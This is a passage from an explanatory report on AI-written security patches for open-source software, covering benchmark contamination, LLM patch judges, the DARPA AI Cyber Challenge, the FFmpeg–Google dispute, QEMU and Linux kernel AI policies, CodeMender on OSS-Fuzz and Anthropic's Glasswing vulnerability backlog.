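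Benchmark scores can also be inflated if an agent's model saw the developers' fix during training. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 25% of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the historical fix. For PatchBench, they moved each flaw into a newer version of the project and rewrote the surrounding code, and the share of near-copies fell to almost zero. The 25% may overstate memorisation, because a simple flaw sometimes has one obvious fix that a model could work out. But it is still a good reason to distrust high scores on old, public bugs.

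### Can a language model judge the patch?

Reading the code can reveal problems that no test input exposes, and CodeMender uses an LLM judge to do this. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, Google researchers Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a judge agrees with people. They first checked whether people agree with each other. Three of the researchers independently assessed 52 patches for five sanitizer bugs, each using their own criteria. Their agreement was 0.31 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about the root cause of some bugs and about whether unnecessary changes should disqualify a patch.

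Shared criteria helped. Three new reviewers reached 0.66 when they worked from one agreed rubric for each bug. Each rubric explains the cause of the bug, lists what a valid fix must do, and gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.

For the main experiment, an LLM drafted a rubric for each bug. One person corrected the draft and another confirmed the changes. People edited 44 of the 50 drafts, most often to remove unnecessary requirements. Some drafts would have rejected any patch that did not copy the developers' solution, and others misstated the cause of the bug.

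Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the corrected rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 bugs. Every patch had already passed the test that exposed its bug, but the human reviewers agreed after discussion that 71 (62%) were invalid. Some of those 71 may still have fixed the flaw, because a rubric could also require a particular coding practice.

The published rates imply these counts:

| | People: valid | People: invalid |
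|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 41 | 22 |
| Judge: invalid | 3 | 49 |

The judge's rejections were much more reliable than its approvals. Only 3 of its 52 rejections were mistakes, while more than a third of the patches it approved were invalid. Its agreement with the human verdicts was 0.57 overall and 0.75 on the 81 patches where the reviewers had been unanimous from the start.

A judge like this is a useful filter, but its approval is not enough to accept a patch. Its performance also depended on rubrics that the LLM drafted from the known correct fix and humans then corrected. A new bug would have no known fix to draft from, and without the human corrections, agreement fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

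The judge may also share the patch-writer's blind spots. If one model, given a crash report, wrongly locates the mistake at the point of the crash, a second model with the same report and similar training may well do the same. Two approvals would then provide little more evidence than one. Shi and colleagues did not compare judges from different model families, which would test this directly. They did find that human reviewers had disagreed about 14 of the 22 patches the judge wrongly approved, so some of these cases were simply difficult.

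One partial remedy is to ask the judge for an input that shows the problem and then run it, as Sarker and Lahiri did. If the programs behave differently on that input, the developer has stronger evidence than a model's opinion. Failing to find such an input doesn't rule out the blind spot.

### Using several checks together

CodeMender has an advantage over agents that check only the triggering input, because a patch that escapes one of its checks may fail another. Google says it uses fuzzing, differential testing, ordinary tests and a judge, which cover most of the list at the start of this section. But Popa and Flynn do not report in their announcement how many wrong patches pass all the checks, and multiplying the checks' separate miss rates would give too low an estimate if they tend to miss the same patches.

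The closest evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven systems had to find and fix 63 flaws, most of which the organisers had planted in real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results and ran two simpler agents on the same flaws for comparison. The simpler agents' patches had to compile, stop the triggering input and pass functional tests. Experts then judged that 20 of the 53 passing patches from Claude Code were wrong (38%), as were 26 of the 57 from the other agent (46%). One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

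The two highest-scoring systems in the competition did better, with error rates of about 16% and 21%. A third system, from the team Shellphish, submitted no wrong patches. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched also contributed to its perfect record. Two other systems had error rates of 68% and 77%, mostly because they submitted many bad patches for one or two challenges.

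The more accurate systems generally tested several triggering inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch. This suggests that checks like CodeMender's help, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the techniques separately, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Models have also improved since then. According to Shen and colleagues, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found that general-purpose agents using the best new models patched the competition's flaws well, and that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent.

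Some wrong patches pass even PatchBench's stricter checks. Shen and colleagues manually reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Codex, and a similar share from the competition's winning system, only partly fixed the root cause. Those checks compared patches with a correct fix, which CodeMender does not have when it patches a new flaw.

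## Why are maintainers of critical software wary of AI-written fixes?

In autumn 2025, the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them reports of security flaws found by its AI without sending fixes. FFmpeg is a library for encoding and decoding audio and video, used by Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and VLC. The dispute is a good argument for tools like CodeMender, which write fixes, but it doesn't show whether maintainers want patches written by an AI.

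### The FFmpeg dispute

Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, reported several flaws to FFmpeg in August and September 2025. Most were of low or medium severity, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The best known was in the decoder for a LucasArts video format. It affected the first 10–20 frames of a game from 1995, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw, but called the report "CVE slop" (a CVE is a public record of a flaw). They asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI on "people's hobby code" and leave the repairs to volunteers. They demanded that the companies "just submit a patch".

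Each report also came with a deadline. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In July 2025, Google announced a trial of an extra step, which also covered Big Sleep (Willis, 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, Google would publicly name the affected project and product and give the date of the deadline, but no technical details. The notices were meant to help companies that build the software into their own products prepare for the fix. FFmpeg suits that purpose because it is in a great many products, but the notices also put its volunteers on a public deadline.

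Google bases its defence of deadlines on experience. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws reported under the deadline policy. Attackers also find many of the same flaws, so keeping quiet does not keep users safe. *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* (Jacobs) reports that Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard also defended publication as a public good. Even a flaw in the 1995 game format can matter, because an attacker can send a malicious file in that format to someone who has never heard of the game.

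These are good reasons to report flaws and set deadlines, but they don't settle who should do the work. Many of Project Zero's reports go to companies with paid security staff, but Nick Wellnhofer maintained the XML library libxml2 without pay. He said he spent hours assessing security reports, and he has since stepped down. Project Zero says its own researchers often suggest a patch, so Google had already accepted the principle behind FFmpeg's complaint.

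In April 2026, FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending "real patches", including one for a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. When someone on X asked why FFmpeg wasn't angry about sloppy AI contributions, the project replied, "Because the patches appear to be written by humans." Yet PiunikaWeb (2026) credited the fixes to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. People may have rewritten the model's patches, or the patches may have been good enough to pass for human work. Either way, FFmpeg still counted human authorship in their favour.

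### The cost of review

Paolo Bonzini, a developer of QEMU, which emulates computers and runs virtual machines, proposed new rules for AI contributions in May 2026. In *docs/devel*, Bonzini (2026) argues that AI reduces the effort of producing a patch but not of understanding it. It may even make review more work, because the reviewer can no longer assume that the submitter thought through every line.

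FFmpeg's developers had a similar discussion in July 2025, after they rejected a series of patches labelled as AI-generated. In *Introducing policies regarding "AI" contributions*, Niedermayer (2025) suggested a rule that tools should reduce maintainers' workload, not increase it. In the same discussion, Denis-Courmont (2025) doubted that a project could credibly stop people from using LLMs. The workload has since become a serious problem. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

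One reply to this wariness is that a patch for a confirmed flaw differs from an unsolicited change, because the maintainer has to deal with the flaw anyway and must either review someone else's fix or work one out from scratch. The Linux kernel's developers seem to accept this. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that an AI assistant used to find and fix bugs must write a fix and test it, and that this step is "not optional", because an assistant able to find a bug can fix it in all but a few very rare cases. It also requires the assistant to try to reproduce any non-trivial bug and to admit what it could not test, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

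Others have tried sending maintainers less raw output and more finished work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 37 merged patches from work with projects including cURL, Go and Python, though some of these added tests or features rather than security fixes.

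The more often AI-written patches are wrong, the less time each one saves. A maintainer can review patches quickly if nearly all are right, but if half are wrong, as in some of the studies in the previous section, the maintainer has to diagnose each flaw independently to tell whether its patch is correct, and diagnosis is most of the work of fixing a flaw.

### Mistakes in code that few people understand

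Much of FFmpeg is in assembly language, which specifies individual processor instructions and which relatively few programmers read well. A ready-made fix would save the most effort in code like this, but reviewers are also most likely to miss subtle mistakes there. Keith Hoodlet, a co-author of the Off-by-1 Labs study, discussed it on a podcast titled *Half of the AI patches don't work*.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, replied to Bonzini that comments and documentation ideally record what the developers intended, and that this record is lost when an LLM writes them from the existing code. This matters for security fixes because a reviewer needs to know the intended behaviour to recognise a patch that preserves a mistake, like the mruby patch that left the code giving a wrong answer. Bonzini's proposal addresses a related risk by requiring contributors to confirm that an AI-written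 regression test fails without the code it is meant to test.

Human developers also write faulty fixes. Google Project Zero has described several cases in which a developer's first patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. It does not say how often this happens, and a fair comparison would need the failure rates of human and AI patches for the same flaws.

### Who answers for the patch?

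When a patch causes trouble a year later, maintainers want to ask its author why it works that way. The Linux kernel handles this with a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents may not add this line or submit anything themselves. A human must review all the AI-written code, sign it and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, who also concluded that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome.

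Having an engineer sign each AI-written patch is a workable answer to the objection, and it lets the kernel benefit from AI without accepting anonymous machine output. But the signature doesn't guarantee that the engineer understands the patch. An engineer who signs hundreds of AI patches to unfamiliar projects may be no more able than the maintainers to explain one of them later.

### Copyright

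An LLM may reproduce code from its training data, including code under a licence that a project cannot accept. Before Bonzini's proposal, QEMU's policy was to decline all AI-generated contributions because it was unclear how anyone could honestly certify where such code came from.

Bonzini argues that the legal risk now looks smaller. Projects that accept AI-assisted code have not had serious legal trouble so far, and the software company Red Hat has judged the risk acceptable. But a group of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing, and even an unfounded claim could distract them for a long time. The proposal therefore allows AI only for mechanical changes, documentation, tests, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines (not counting tests), because the project could easily remove such code later. Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand.

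Maydell objected to that exception, arguing that if the purpose is to limit the damage from code that QEMU might have to remove, the limit should apply to the whole project and not depend on one maintainer's opinion. Michael Tsirkin, also of QEMU, suggested that a maintainer might be able to tell when code is so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is very unlikely.

Many security fixes would fit within 20 lines. CodeMender's XML repair, for example, changed only a few. But a length limit could encourage the wrong sort of patch, because a check at the point of the crash is usually shorter than a repair of the root cause.

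### Google's answer

In July 2026, Google began attaching CodeMender patches to OSS-Fuzz reports of memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects. OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the crash details and the surrounding source code. CodeMender explores several possible causes in parallel, then writes a patch. Starting from fuzzing helps with the common complaint about false reports. OSS-Fuzz produces very few because it has an input that makes the program fail.

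Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI patches cost maintainers more than they are worth, and describe four safeguards:

- Google checks each project's contribution rules, and sends no patches if the project restricts AI code.
- It tests every patch in an isolated environment, to confirm that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests.
- Google engineers review the proposed patches.
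- A project can opt out at any time by changing its OSS-Fuzz settings.

This design is considerate and responds directly to the FFmpeg complaint. Respecting bans on AI-written code also deals with copyright for the projects that worry about it most, but it leaves them with a report and no fix, as FFmpeg was. A partial policy like Bonzini's would be harder to apply, since Google would have to judge whether each patch was small enough. Projects already in OSS-Fuzz get patches by default, so a project without an AI policy has to act to stop them. The Linux rules would require someone to sign for each patch, but Kilian and Ingram do not say who does.

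The engineers' review is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it makes Google do the work of rejecting bad patches. But Kilian and Ingram call it "a temporary measure during this beta phase", and do not say what would end it or replace it. If Google removed it without a replacement, volunteers would have to catch the bad patches. In the 2024 experiment, 10–20% of the patches that passed the tests were bad.

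More automated checking could replace some of the engineers' review, but wrong patches can pass several checks. It would be safer to publish how often the engineers reject patches and reduce their review only after that rate has stayed very low, with engineers still reading a random sample. Google does not appear to have published how many OSS-Fuzz patches maintainers have accepted, either, and public reactions from maintainers who received them are hard to find. Some silence is expected because OSS-Fuzz sends its reports privately at first, but after four months Google should be able to give totals without revealing any individual flaw.

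### The cost of waiting

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in critical software, shows how large the backlog has become. These are Anthropic's counts for open-source projects:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic later removed duplicates. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low figure in May: most reports were recent, some fixes had gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. *Project Glasswing* also reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably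 covers only flaws already patched, so the final one will be longer.

The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before an outside firm had checked them, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some will be false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, found that only one of five reported flaws was a real vulnerability. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202, so the patch counts should be treated with some caution too.

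It is also unclear how much of the backlog AI-written patches would clear. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for companies, customers used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This suggests that open source mainly lacks people to check and approve patches, and that a tool that writes more patches helps only if approving each one takes less time than writing a fix from scratch.

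Still, leaving a known flaw in place is also risky, because someone else may find it, and AI makes this easier. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, as InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reported. That leaves maintainers less time to release a fix. A fair test of an AI patch therefore compares it with the human fix that would otherwise arrive later, and takes into account that users have no protection while they wait.

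Whether AI patches shorten the time that software stays vulnerable depends on how often they are wrong and how long the errors go unnoticed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a correct human fix would take 90 days and a maintainer could merge an AI patch after 10, but a wrong patch leaves the flaw open for another 365 days because everyone thinks it is fixed. If a fraction *q* of merged AI patches are wrong, the average exposure is 10 + 365*q* days, which is shorter than 90 days if *q* is below about 22%. If people discovered the wrong patches after 100 days instead, the average exposure would be shorter with AI patches at any error rate below 80%.

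The case for accepting an imperfect AI patch depends heavily, and equally, on how quickly someone would notice a problem with it and how quickly a human would otherwise fix the bug. OSS-Fuzz helps catch bad patches because it keeps fuzzing the program after the merge. In 2021, the median OSS-Fuzz bug took only 5.3 days to fix, so an AI patch would save little time. But about 10% of bugs passed the 90-day deadline, and the case for accepting an imperfect patch is much stronger for those.

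The example leaves out features that a patch breaks, and it treats all days of exposure as equally dangerous. Exposure is more dangerous once a patch is public, because attackers study patches to learn about the flaws behind them. Google Project Zero considers publishing a source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw. A patch that only partly works can therefore help attackers find the flaw while the program is still vulnerable.
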